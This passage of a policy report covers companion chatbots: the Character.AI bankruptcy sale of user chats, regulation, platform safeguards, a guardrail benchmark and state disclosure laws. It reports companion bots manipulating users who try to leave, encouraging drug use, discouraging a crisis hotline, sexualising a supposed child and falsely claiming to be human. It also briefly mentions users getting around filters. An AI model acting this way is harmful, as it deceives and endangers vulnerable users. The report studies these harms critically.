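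Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect users in any sale. They alleged, among other things, that bots had encouraged children to use illegal drugs and hide content from their parents, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026). They also warned that a buyer could reverse Character.AI's limits on minors' access because the company had adopted them voluntarily, as the Illinois Attorney General explained.

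The early sale documents gave the states reason to worry. The company's 48-page draft contract included none of the nine conditions the states had set for any buyer (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The draft also did not count state investigations as a serious problem with what was for sale.

In mid-November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as the opening bidder for the app, with a bid of $10 million in cash. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the agreement did not require the buyer to keep existing privacy protections. Character.AI asked to keep the bidder's backer secret, arguing that disclosure could expose its investment strategy. The judge made the company name the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New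 York investment firm.

Forty-two attorneys general objected to the planned auction of Character.AI users' private chats. The sale covered chats from more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). Each chat was linked to the user's profile and IP address, and to a risk score if the company had flagged that user. Some users had described suicidal thoughts or eating disorders to "therapist" characters. Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration".

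Character.ai announced on December 2 that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for its app with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is to pay $20 million to license some of the technology, but will not get the app or the chat histories. The bankruptcy judge still has to approve both deals at a hearing set for December 7 and 8.

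The company now promises that the buyer will not receive any under-18 accounts or their data. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it denies that the deal is a data sale, arguing that users' information is moving with the platform so that they can keep their characters and chats. This is a fair point, since many users would be upset if deleting everything meant losing a companion of two years.

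However, the promise refers to the accounts of under-18 users, so it may not protect children who gave a false age, or adults whose chats date from when they were 15. Adults' confessions to "therapist" characters will also transfer. The announcement describes the buyer as committed to high safety and privacy standards, but the states said a new owner could drop such a commitment. If the judge writes the protections into the sale order, the buyer will have to follow them.

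### Replika and the regulators

Replika users normally set up their own companions, so there is no other creator to blame for harm, and attention turns to the company. In January 2025, three American advocacy groups, the Tech Justice Law Project, the Young People's Alliance and Encode, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Replika. They alleged that its advertising exaggerated the scientific evidence for its benefits and its design encouraged emotional dependence. Their examples included bots that sent very intimate messages early in conversations with users, and offers of paid upgrades during emotionally or sexually charged conversations.

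The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive or unfair business practices without proving that a bot caused a death. That makes consumer law a better fit for everyday manipulation than a wrongful-death suit. But a complaint from advocacy groups is only a request for an investigation.

In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million. It found that Luka had lacked a valid legal basis for processing users' data and had no working age checks in early 2023, although the company said the app was not for minors. Unlike most of the American cases, this one led to a penalty, but the penalty was for how Replika handled data, not for how its companions treated people.

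### What the EU bans

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to distort a person's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and the result must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

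Most of the pressure that companion bots put on users who try to end a chat would probably fall below that threshold. A user who stays an extra minute or so has changed a decision but hardly suffered significant harm. A companion that persuaded a user over several months to stop taking prescribed medication would come much closer. A bot that gradually draws someone away from friends falls between these cases. It could do serious harm, but a regulator would struggle to identify the decision it distorted.

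The word "purposefully" is also hard to apply when a model produces manipulative replies without being instructed to. xAI wrote Ani's jealousy into her instructions, but on other platforms a guilt trip may come from the model alone. According to the Act's preamble, a company need not intend the harm, but a regulator would still have to show that the technique itself was manipulative or deceptive in the sense the ban requires.

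A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and it also has a threshold of significant harm. It could protect children, but the list doesn't include loneliness. Eom and colleagues argue that the Act as a whole was written with task-based systems in mind and is poorly suited to harms that build up over weeks or months.

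### A duty of care

A duty of care would require companies to take reasonable precautions before anyone is hurt. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a federal duty of care for chatbots. Developers and deployers would have to design and run their products in ways that prevent or reduce reasonably foreseeable harms to minors, test for those harms, and publish the results. If a child was still hurt, a court could consider whether the company had taken reasonable care.

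The group mainly argues that voluntary promises don't last. No US federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children, and large AI companies have kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Some states have begun to legislate, including California with its companion-chatbot law, SB 243. The Character.AI sale supports the group's argument, because a legal duty would bind whoever owned the platform.

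The proposal protects only minors, but the woman whose companion threatened suicide was 21. Extending the duty to adults would be harder to justify, because adults have a stronger claim to choose a dark or possessive character. A narrower duty might avoid that conflict by covering only pressure on the user's real decisions, such as whether to leave or pay, and not the content of the story.

Foreseeability would also become easier to prove over time. An operator in 2022 could plausibly say it had not expected its bots to plead with departing users. After the published audit of farewells, the same defence would be much less convincing.

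### The cost to small creators

Making creators liable for everything their characters say could fall hardest on people with little power to prevent harm. A 15-year-old who created a school bully character, for example, would be liable for replies they never saw, from a model they did not choose. Few hobbyists would take that risk, and the most careful would probably be the least likely to.

Putting all the liability on companies could hurt small creators indirectly. A platform that fears lawsuits may delete every villain or let only approved writers publish. Goldman similarly argues that if model makers are strictly liable for whatever others build with their models, they may stop letting outside developers use them, which would leave the market to a few large firms.

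These objections are good reasons to match each party's duty to what it can foresee and change. A creator could be liable for knowingly writing a character to hurt people, such as an anorexia coach, but not for what the model improvises. The platform would be responsible for failures it could detect across many characters. The AI Act already makes a similar distinction, since its duties for "deployers" don't apply to people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes.

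This division of responsibility works less well for character cards that people run on their own computers, because no platform is involved. If the card's author is also anonymous, the user may be the only person a court could hold responsible.

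## What safeguards have platforms tried, and do they work?

Platforms have added safeguards at every stage, from the form a creator fills in to the checks on a character's replies. Most target forbidden content or underage users, so a character that makes an adult feel guilty can get past nearly all of them. It is also hard to tell how well they work, because companies announce safeguards much more often than they publish results.

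### Filters when a character is created

Character.AI checks the text that creators enter for banned words, such as slurs. This filter costs little to run and stops careless rule-breakers, but it doesn't account for context, and creators can evade it by choosing other words.

Sometimes the filter misses even an obvious case. Kieserman and colleagues found a character whose description called him a "pedophile", and he was still on the site several months after they reported him to Character.AI. One case can't show how often this happens, but a better word list alone would not have solved the problem here, because the company left the character up even after a specific report.

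A language model could check a character's whole definition instead of searching it for keywords, but it would still depend on what the creator chose to write. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes suicide-themed characters whose profiles often advertised "suicide prevention" and "mental health support", but which romanticised suicide in conversation. One, called "Angel to Dead", acted offended when the journalists testing it said they wanted human help, and discouraged them from contacting a crisis hotline. A filter could easily have approved those profiles, so a platform also needs to test how a character talks.

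### Review before a character spreads

A platform could let creators use a new character immediately but test it before recommending it to strangers. Testing could focus on the most popular characters. In Lee and Joseph's collection, only about 48,000 characters received most of the interactions. Software could hold test conversations with all of them, and people could review the worst results. The platform could keep little-used characters out of recommendations until they attracted more users.

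Character.AI has restricted which characters minors can find. Its guidelines, as copied in ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Community Guidelines*, gave teenagers "a narrower set of Characters" out of hundreds of millions. Harrison Dupré calls the company's approach to safety across the whole library deeply reactive.

Kieserman and colleagues suggest letting users hide characters written for intimacy, and adding detailed tags and content warnings like those on the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own. This would help people avoid such characters without removing them for everyone else. But users may overlook warnings. Unlike a tag on a fan-fiction story, a tag on a chatbot describes only what the creator planned, because the chatbot writes its part during the conversation.

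### Limits on who may chat

Character.AI has gone furthest in restricting minors. After the first lawsuit over a teenager's death was filed in October 2024, it added a notice that appeared after an hour on the platform, according to *Is Character AI safe for kids?*, a guide by Qustodio, which sells parental-control software.

Character.AI then gave under-18s a separate version of its model, designed to prevent romantic or suggestive conversations, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. It also filtered this model's replies more strictly than those for adults and stopped teenagers from editing them. This closed a loophole, because a user could rewrite a bot's last reply to include text the filter would have blocked, and the model would continue from there.

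On October 29, 2025, the company went further and announced it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25, Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day. Teenagers could still make videos with characters, according to a summary of the announcement by MLex (2025), a regulatory news service. The company also promised to fund an independent non-profit, the AI Safety Lab. Dataconomy reported that the ban took full effect on schedule and that the company now offered teenagers "Stories", a form of guided fiction, instead.

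Character.AI built a model for teenagers and later decided to bar them from open-ended chats. Its stated reasons included questions from regulators and an "evolving landscape around AI and teens", and it was also facing lawsuits, so the decision doesn't prove that the model had failed.

Banning minors requires knowing who is under 18. Character.AI's software estimates a user's age partly from the characters they choose, according to techyes' *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*, a copy of a report by The Verge. This could misclassify adults who like school stories as minors and teenagers who prefer mafia bosses as adults. The company's chief executive acknowledged that people can get around any age check.

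In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for an American technology think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that age verification and blanket bans repeat ineffective social media policies and cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. The objection to bans is reasonable for a homework assistant but weaker for a library in which many popular characters are possessive or violent. Still, teenagers who used characters for comfort or to rehearse difficult conversations did lose something.

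Even a perfect age check does nothing for adults.

### Rules on other platforms

In January 2026, Meta also paused teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide while it developed a version for them that would keep to subjects such as education, sport and hobbies (Diallo, 2026, *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*). Its internal guidelines had allowed its companions to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, according to press coverage cited in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Mohi and colleagues, 2025).

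OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT but changes how it treats them. The company's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) set out separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* that OpenAI introduced a stricter teen mode in August 2026 and said it would try to enrol young users automatically. Parents can also link their accounts to their children's, but the warnings they get are unreliable. In a test described in Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations.

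Replika is meant for adults only. JanitorAI, a more permissive character library, gives its moderators a lot of discretion. Its *Content Guidelines Glossary* allows them to remove content that is misleading, deliberately ambiguous or written to get around the rules. Moderators could use this rule to remove a suicide-themed character with a reassuring profile, if they looked at it.

| Platform | Main safeguard | Who or what it may miss |
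|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | No open-ended chat for under-18s | Adults, and minors who pass as adults |
| Meta | Pause on teenagers' access to characters | Adults, and minors who pass as adults |
| OpenAI | Stricter mode for teenagers | Teenagers whom the software takes for adults |
| Replika | Adults only | Pressure on adult users |
| JanitorAI | Removal at moderators' discretion | Private chats, which its list of covered content doesn't mention |

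An age rule has little to do with emotional pressure. Replika has an age rule, but it was still one of the apps that pressed users to stay when they were leaving.

### Checks on each reply

Software can also check a character's replies and block harmful ones before the user sees them. But blocking one message leaves the character and the rest of the conversation unchanged. Brinsa describes a test in which a researcher posed as a 12-year-old and talked to a Character.AI character called Kai, who gave his age as 21. When the filter removed a message from a sexual exchange, Kai tried to move the supposed child to a private chat, although they were already in one.

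A filter also has to detect harm that takes several messages to appear. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested how often such harm appears when ten language models play companions. The study used 1,300 situations, 100 for each of 13 kinds of harm, including self-harm, verbal abuse, control and manipulation. Each situation had a simulated user, a companion suited to that user and a reason for them to talk.

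One language model played the user and tried to provoke a particular harmful behaviour. The model playing the companion received only its character description and the conversation. A third model judged whether the companion had behaved harmfully. Its verdicts closely matched those of human readers on a sample of 390 conversations.

The researchers ran each situation separately at four lengths, where a turn is one message from the user and one reply.

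| Length of conversation | Unsafe conversations, average of ten models |
|---|---|
| 1 turn | 9.8% |
| 3 turns | 19.7% |
| 5 turns | 25.1% |
| 7 turns | 28.1% |

Of the seven-turn conversations that became unsafe, 83.58% did so after the first turn. Testing only the companion's first reply would have missed all of those.

That percentage doesn't mean that companions become more dangerous as a conversation goes on. If failures were equally likely to begin at any of the seven turns, 85.7% would begin after the first, slightly more than the researchers found. Similarly, 57.1% would begin after the third turn, but only 43.56% did. Longer conversations may fail more often because they give the user more chances to provoke a failure.

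The rates also depend on how hard the simulated user pushes. In a smaller comparison, 18.65% of conversations became unsafe when Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, as in the main test, but only 5.13% did with GPT-4o mini in that role. The benchmark is therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often ordinary users encounter harm. The models differed widely. After seven turns, GPT-5.6 Luna had failed in 5.39% of conversations and Qwen3-32B in 57.91%.

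CompanionSafe argues that even the safest models remain weak against harms specific to relationships. The five safest models failed in 9.54% of conversations about disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity, compared with 6.37% for the other nine harms. But infidelity, which includes a companion declaring love for someone else, accounts for nearly all of the gap. These models failed in 18.57% of infidelity conversations on average, so the other three relationship harms averaged about 6.5% ((4 × 9.54 − 18.57) ÷ 3). An unfaithful character can hurt a user, but infidelity is also a common plot in romance. The result is therefore weak evidence that these models are especially prone to manipulation.

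### What a trained guardrail gains and costs

The same team used the failures to train CompanionGuard, a separate model that checks whether the latest reply in a conversation is harmful. From each failed conversation, they made an unsafe example that ended with the first harmful reply and a safe example that ended one reply earlier. These pairs train the model to detect where a conversation goes wrong. Training took about half an hour on eight powerful chips.

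On 857 new examples, CompanionGuard was right 73.51% of the time and wrongly flagged 27.05% of the safe replies. Together, these figures give the full results:

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 528 unsafe replies | 390 | 138 |
| 329 safe replies | 89 | 240 |

It therefore missed about 26% of the unsafe replies. Its false alarms would matter even more on a real platform, where most replies are harmless. If 2% of 10,000 replies were unsafe, a guardrail with these error rates would catch about 148 of the 200 unsafe replies and flag about 2,650 of the 9,800 safe ones, so roughly 95% of its flags would be wrong. The true share would probably be lower, because the test's safe examples came from conversations that were about to go wrong, and ordinary chat should be easier to judge.

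CompanionGuard was also much better at spotting control than manipulation. On a 100-point scale that combines the share of cases a system catches with the share of its flags that are right, it scored 78 for control and 46 for manipulation. The general-purpose guardrail it was based on scored zero for both, even when given the same list of harms. Orders and threats are easier to recognise than a guilt trip, which may contain no hostile words.

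A platform could make false alarms less disruptive by having the model write another reply instead of showing an error. A wrongly flagged joke, for example, would be replaced with a different one. This would use more computing power, and an overly cautious guardrail could still make every villain character bland.

### Limits over long use

Character.AI's one-hour notice and temporary two-hour limit were both based on time spent on the platform. Users can ignore the notice, and no published study seems to show whether it leads people to log off. The limit is harder to ignore, but the company says users now average two hours a day on the platform, so a two-hour limit would affect only people whose use is at least average.

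Time is also a poor measure of dependence, since people may use a chatbot heavily without depending on it, or become dependent with only light use. Deng and colleagues consider time notices necessary but insufficient, because they can't detect harm that appears after a conversation ends. They suggest looking for warning signs that last or keep returning, instead of judging each message separately.

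Checking several replies together can also make an unreliable guardrail more useful. Suppose software acts only when CompanionGuard flags at least three of the last five replies. If the guardrail's errors were independent, five safe replies would set off a false alarm about 13% of the time, compared with 27% for a single reply. The software would catch a run of five unsafe replies about 88% of the time, compared with 74% for one. The actual gain would be smaller, because a guardrail that misreads a villain's first line will probably misread the next one too. The user would also receive some harmful replies before the software acted.

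### Limiting the emotional levers

A rule for responding to goodbyes is one of the most promising ways to reduce manipulation. When a user says they are leaving, the platform could tell the model to say goodbye briefly, then check that reply for pressure to stay. The rule could cover every character, and its mistakes would affect few messages because the check applies only to replies to goodbyes. The wellness app Flourish already lets users leave without such pressure.

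Banning appeals to guilt would not be enough, because the message that kept people longest in the experiments relied on curiosity ("one more thing"). An operator could obey the ban and keep people even longer by switching to similar hooks. A better rule would stop the bot from asking for another reply or hinting at something it hasn't told the user, while still letting it say goodbye in character.

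Capping possessive traits is harder. A platform could delete words such as "obsessive" from character definitions, but this would spoil many stories users chose and miss characters who become jealous without being told to. It could instead use a steering vector to limit the trait inside the model. Kirk and colleagues found that users' instructions barely changed the warmth of a steered chatbot, so a creator might find such a cap hard to override. But their vector controlled relationship-seeking, so researchers would still have to test whether one could limit possessiveness without making characters dull.

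A cap on jealousy would also do less harm to fiction if it depended on whom the character was jealous of. A character could resent a rival duke but not the user's real friend Priya. The model would sometimes confuse fictional and real people, but it could prompt the user to clarify ambiguous cases.

Platforms could also show users what a public character is like. The parents and child-development experts whom Yu and colleagues interviewed suggested cards that disclose a character's age, values and likely behaviour, along with ratings like those for films and games. Platforms could also let each user make their own copy of a character less jealous. Creators may object to publishing a character's full text, because strangers could copy it and it might give away the ending of a mystery. A short list of the traits that affect the user would avoid most of these problems.

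Such a list should draw on test conversations as well as the creator's text, because the model can add traits the creator didn't write.

### Responding to signs of distress

The last proposal is to protect users more when they seem distressed. Deng and colleagues want platforms to do this without diagnosing anyone. A platform could ask new users why they have come, then recommend fewer high-risk characters and more mentor or friend characters to those who may be vulnerable. It could also offer support after a worrying conversation. The difficulty is deciding which characters are high-risk. The team's evidence against romantic partner characters is weak, and a lonely user may want one for good reasons.

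People also disagree about what counts as a warning sign. Yu and colleagues showed 8 parents and 13 experts excerpts from young people's real Character.AI chats. Parents tended to treat a single mention of suicide or flirtation as high risk, whereas experts looked for repeated references and growing dependence. Parents wanted notifications about a wide range of topics, but experts preferred to involve other people only in a crisis. The experts' approach would produce fewer false alarms and leave teenagers more privacy, but help could come too late in a sudden crisis.

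A single message can be hard to interpret, even on a serious subject. In the study by Deng and colleagues, a user asked Walter White, the chemistry teacher turned drug maker from *Breaking Bad*, whether he had preferred to die or go to prison, and the character chose death. The user may only have been discussing the plot, but someone considering suicide could ask the same question. The character could answer briefly and check how the user was feeling. When a user clearly describes a plan to die, the platform should end the role-play and not resume it. Character.AI's filter failed to do this in MIRROR-Eval.

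### Fiction, privacy and migration

Safeguards can spoil harmless stories. Kieserman and colleagues found that Character.AI users complained to one another that filters cut replies off midway and made characters passive, and that some users shared ways around the filters. But safeguards don't have to break the story. On the research platform built by Deng and colleagues, a character called Angel Dust turned down an explicit request with a joke and stayed in character. Even so, users' moods sometimes dropped after tactful refusals like this.

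Safeguards that screen for distress also create a record of it, such as the risk scores among the user data in Character.AI's bankruptcy sale. The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman, as did 39 states and Washington, D.C. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). A platform could reduce the privacy risk by deleting its records of warning signs when a conversation ends. But it would then miss the patterns over weeks that experts consider most informative, so users should be able to choose whether the platform keeps these records.

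Strict rules may also drive people to platforms with fewer protections, or to characters they run on their own computers. Kieserman and colleagues raise this concern about heavy limits on sexual content, and some of the Reddit posts they studied discuss moving to other sites. The risk is greatest when a rule removes what people came for, as Character.AI's ban did for teenagers. No published study seems to have followed those teenagers to see whether they stopped using companions or found them elsewhere. A rule against pressuring users to stay when they say goodbye is much less likely to drive people away, since few choose a companion for that pressure.

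## Do disclosure rules and reminders protect users?

Platforms adopted most of these safeguards by choice, but a growing number of laws require them to tell users that a companion bot isn't human. Such notices probably help people who are confused about what they are talking to. There is much less reason to think the notices protect people who know the bot isn't human and are attached to it anyway. No published experiment seems to have tested the repeated reminders that several laws require.

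### Four things a platform could disclose

A law could require a platform to tell users that the bot is not human, who wrote the character, which emotional traits it has, and how the operator profits from longer use. For Wren, the invented bookseller, the notice might read: "Wren is an AI character. Another user wrote her. She acts possessive when you mention other people. We earn more if you chat for longer."

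Most laws require platforms to disclose only that the user is talking to AI. MultiState's comparison *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (June 2026) found that every American state law on companion bots requires this notice. It counted twelve states with such laws, although it names only eleven. The California, New York and Connecticut laws described below don't require a platform to name a character's creator, list its traits or explain how the company makes money.

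California requires platforms to warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, but not to explain why. A proposed New York law would require a warning about psychological risks and dependency, according to BillTrack50's *NY A09317* (2025), which listed the bill as in committee in January 2026.

Since October 2026, Connecticut has required companies that sell AI subscriptions to tell customers in writing whether they can remove or reduce features. This notice would have been useful to the Replika users who paid for erotic role-play and lost it overnight in 2023, but it doesn't cover how a companion will treat its users.

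### What the laws require

| Law | When the platform must give notice | Minors | Enforcement | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | If a reasonable person would take the bot for a human | Notice to known minors, then every three hours | Injured users can sue | January 2026 |
| New York's companion law | Once a day, then every three hours of continued chat | Same as adults | Attorney general | November 2025 |
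| Connecticut SB 5 | If a reasonable person would take the bot for a human: a constant label, or once a day and every three hours | Hourly instead of three-hourly | Attorney general | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious | No separate interval | National authorities | August 2026 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires platforms to tell adults that a companion chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human. Someone who picks a character from a library of AI characters is hard to describe as misled, so the platform may never have to notify them. For users it knows are minors, the platform must disclose that the bot is AI, then repeat this every three hours and suggest a break. It must provide these reminders "by default", which suggests that users may be able to turn them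 off.

An early draft of California's law was stricter. According to the state's Senate Judiciary Committee, it required operators to notify every user at the start of a chat and every three hours afterwards, and to take reasonable steps to stop bots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. The final law has neither provision. It keeps a weaker notice requirement but omits the rule that dealt most directly with emotional manipulation.

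New York requires its notice whether or not anyone is misled. But its law covers a narrower set of bots, according to AGORA's archived copy of *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025). It applies only to companions that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue about personal matters, so a character that never raises the user's feelings first could fall outside it. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for a violation, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund.

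The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), usually called SB 5, lets a platform choose between a label that stays on screen and repeated notices. *SB 5 in Five*, an analysis by the privacy think tank FPF, suggests that platforms could end up showing notices to all users at the hourly interval for minors, since one schedule is easier to run than two.

All three states also require operators to have a protocol for referring users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a crisis service. Connecticut's protocol must also cover threats of imminent violence and provide a further referral, in line with clinical best practice, if the user expresses such thoughts again. From July 2027, California will require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That count will not include people in crisis whom the software missed.

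In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to build systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. It makes an exception where this is obvious, which probably covers many character libraries. The article does not require later reminders or a crisis protocol. Fines for violations can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed a more active approach in draft rules on human-like AI services. Platforms would have to remind users that they were talking to AI when they first used the service, when they logged in again and when the platform detected signs of excessive reliance. Platforms would also have to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, have a human take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide, and get a guardian's consent before minors used emotional companions. The draft also barred companion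 services from obstructing users who wanted to leave, which addresses the pressure to stay when users say goodbye much more directly than a notice does.

### From notices to bans

American states have started to regulate what companion chatbots do as well as what platforms disclose. Connecticut's law will require measures to protect users under 18 from manipulative techniques intended to prolong a chat. These techniques include excessive praise, asking for gifts to keep the relationship going, and simulating loneliness or guilt when the user wants to leave. The law covers several of the emotional tactics described earlier.

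Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, reads this part as letting private individuals sue, while FPF says only the attorney general can enforce it. The text supports FPF's reading, because it assigns enforcement "solely" to the attorney general. But unlike the section on notices, it doesn't explicitly bar private suits, which may explain the disagreement.

California passed further laws in September 2026. They include a duty to assess and reduce risks to children. They also limit children's chatbot sessions, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

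New York went furthest. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which the governor signed on October 28, bans twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature for minors and for anyone whose age the operator hasn't checked. A bot may not flatter these users, make emotional appeals, imply that it has a personal relationship with them, or use personal matters that they mentioned in an earlier session. The law comes close to banning companion bots for these users, because such bots depend on remembering the user and claiming a relationship.

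The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. The law's text gives a starting date of January 1, 2027, but according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), one news report gave June 1 and an approval memo might have changed the date. In Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), FPF analyst Justine Gluck said several of the categories are broadly worded or undefined, and asked where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins. For example, telling a 16-year-old "Good question!" may count as flattery.

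Adults who pass an age check get none of this protection, but they still get the daily notice because the new law leaves the older law in place.

### Who must comply when a user wrote the character

California's law is the clearest about who must notify users. Its duties fall on whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available, so Character.AI would have to give the notice, rather than the user who wrote the character.

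New York and Connecticut define an operator as any person or business that "provides" a companion to a user or operates one for them. Read literally, that might include someone who publishes a character for strangers. But it would make little sense to hold creators to these duties, because they can't label the platform's screen, run a suicide protocol or time a reminder.

Connecticut also exempts anyone who supplies an AI model or system to others but doesn't solely determine its use, its interface or the setting it runs in. This evidently protects model makers. A platform might also try to use the exemption by arguing that character creators help decide what each character is for. That would be a strained reading of a law about companions, but the law isn't in force yet and no court has interpreted it.

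In the EU, the transparency duty falls on the provider of the AI system, which for a hosted character is usually the platform. If someone runs a downloaded character card on their own computer, there may be no operator to give a notice under any of these laws, though the user at least knows what they installed.

### Characters that say they are human

A notice does less good if the character contradicts it. In early November 2026, Phillips, a technology-law scholar at the University of Leicester, asked several bots whether they were human. In five of the seven conversations, the bot said it was, according to the answers she published in *The Ticker Tape*.

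Asked whether it was human, a time-traveller character on Character.AI replied, "Yes, I am. Why do you ask?" The site's Oscar Wilde character said he was "quite human, I assure you", and a Kindroid character answered, "I am, mostly." A Nomi companion said it definitely thought it was human, and when Phillips asked whether anyone on the platform was AI, it said it couldn't tell whether it was AI itself. On Nastia, another companion app, one bot claimed to be "fully flesh and blood", but a second said it was not quite human. The general chatbot Pi said plainly that it was an AI.

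The published extracts show that in late 2026 a direct question didn't reliably get an honest answer. They come from seven conversations picked by one author, so they can't show how often this happens. They also don't show what the characters' definitions contained or whether a disclaimer was on the screen.

The five claims also differ in how deceptive they are. Few adults who chat with Oscar Wilde, who died in 1900, will conclude that he is alive and typing. His answer is in character, and "I am a language model" would spoil the scene. That justification doesn't apply to the Nastia bot, which assured Phillips that it was answering "straight-up" and then asked whether she had been talking to "sketchy characters". Those replies would have left someone with real doubts more confused.

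Disclosure is difficult when a user asks a character whether it is human, because the software often can't tell whether the question is sincere or part of the story. The user may be writing dialogue for a scene with a vampire, or may be a 13-year-old who has started to wonder after the last few weeks with a boyfriend character.

California's law and New York's 2025 law require notices but don't forbid a character from denying them. Connecticut's law will require operators to take reasonable measures to stop companions from claiming to be human to users of any age, explicitly including when the user asks. It has no exception for fiction, so the Wilde character would have to change his answer. He could stay in character by calling the question a bore, as he did, and talking about champagne without claiming to be human, while the platform displayed "Oscar Wilde is an AI character" under the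 reply.

New York's October law is much stricter. For the users it covers, a bot may not suggest that it is a "real or fictional" character that is human, alive or has human emotions. Read literally, this rules out the detective, the Victorian novelist and even a friendly dragon, which is alive. The rule would protect the 13-year-old with the boyfriend character, but it would also prohibit harmless stories that nobody mistakes for reality.

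### Do reminders change what people do?

Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker, explained the theory behind the state's notices in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. He said that people know a companion is AI but start to react as if it were human, and that a reminder interrupts their developing attachment.

The first half of this theory is plausible. Freire and colleagues cite a classic experiment in which people watched an animation of moving triangles and circles and saw a story of pursuit, fear and escape. If simple shapes can prompt that reaction, a companion that remembers the user's birthday can too. The second half is harder to support, because if knowing that the bot is a machine doesn't prevent the reaction, it is unclear why a reminder would.

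The closest experiments tested a single disclosure rather than repeated reminders. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive sales calls from a chatbot or a human. When the chatbot disclosed at the start of the call that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by nearly 80%. The effect was weaker among customers who had more experience with AI. Disclosure can therefore have a large effect when people would otherwise assume they are talking to a person. Most users of companion apps already know they are talking to a chatbot, so they learn nothing new from a notice.

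In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how labels affect emotional support. Across nine studies, 6,282 people received supportive replies written by AI, some labelled as coming from a human and others from AI. They found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had sent them. An AI label can therefore make the same words less comforting, which might loosen a user's attachment or only make the user feel worse. The participants had no relationship with the sender, so the studies can't show which would happen to someone who has talked to the same companion for a year.

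The legal schedule for reminders would also limit any effect. The average Character.AI user chats for two hours a day, which even in one sitting is too short to trigger a three-hour reminder, so an average adult in New York would see one notice a day. The heaviest users would see more, and someone who chatted for 19 hours without a pause would get six reminders after the first notice. But none of the three state laws defines how long a pause must be to restart the clock.

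Researchers could test reminders properly by randomly assigning existing companion users to no notice, a constant label, hourly pop-ups, or pop-ups every three hours. They could then compare the groups' time spent with the chatbot, loneliness, and attempts to cut down over a month or two.

### The case against reminders, and the reply

Critics can object that most users already know the chatbot isn't a person, so reminders give them no new information. The woman whose Character.AI boyfriend threatened suicide knew that he wasn't real, and the threat frightened her anyway.

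Reminders could also do harm. Suppose a widower with no family nearby talks to a companion every evening and feels less alone while he does. After three hours, a message reminds him that he isn't talking to a human. He already knew that, but now he feels foolish and has nobody else to call. If the message appears while he is confiding something painful, he may stop. The grief of Replika users whose companions suddenly turned cold suggests that abrupt changes in a companion's manner can hurt, though a brief notice is a much smaller disruption than losing a partner's personality. Researchers haven't tested whether reminders help users or whether they make isolated people lonelier.

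Some users are confused about whether a character is real. Children are more likely to believe a character that insists it is. Adults with dementia or in a psychotic episode may believe it too, and so may someone who was sure at first that it wasn't real but has since spent months with a companion that claims to have feelings. For these users, even one clear notice could prevent a serious mistake, such as treating a "therapist" character as a licensed professional.

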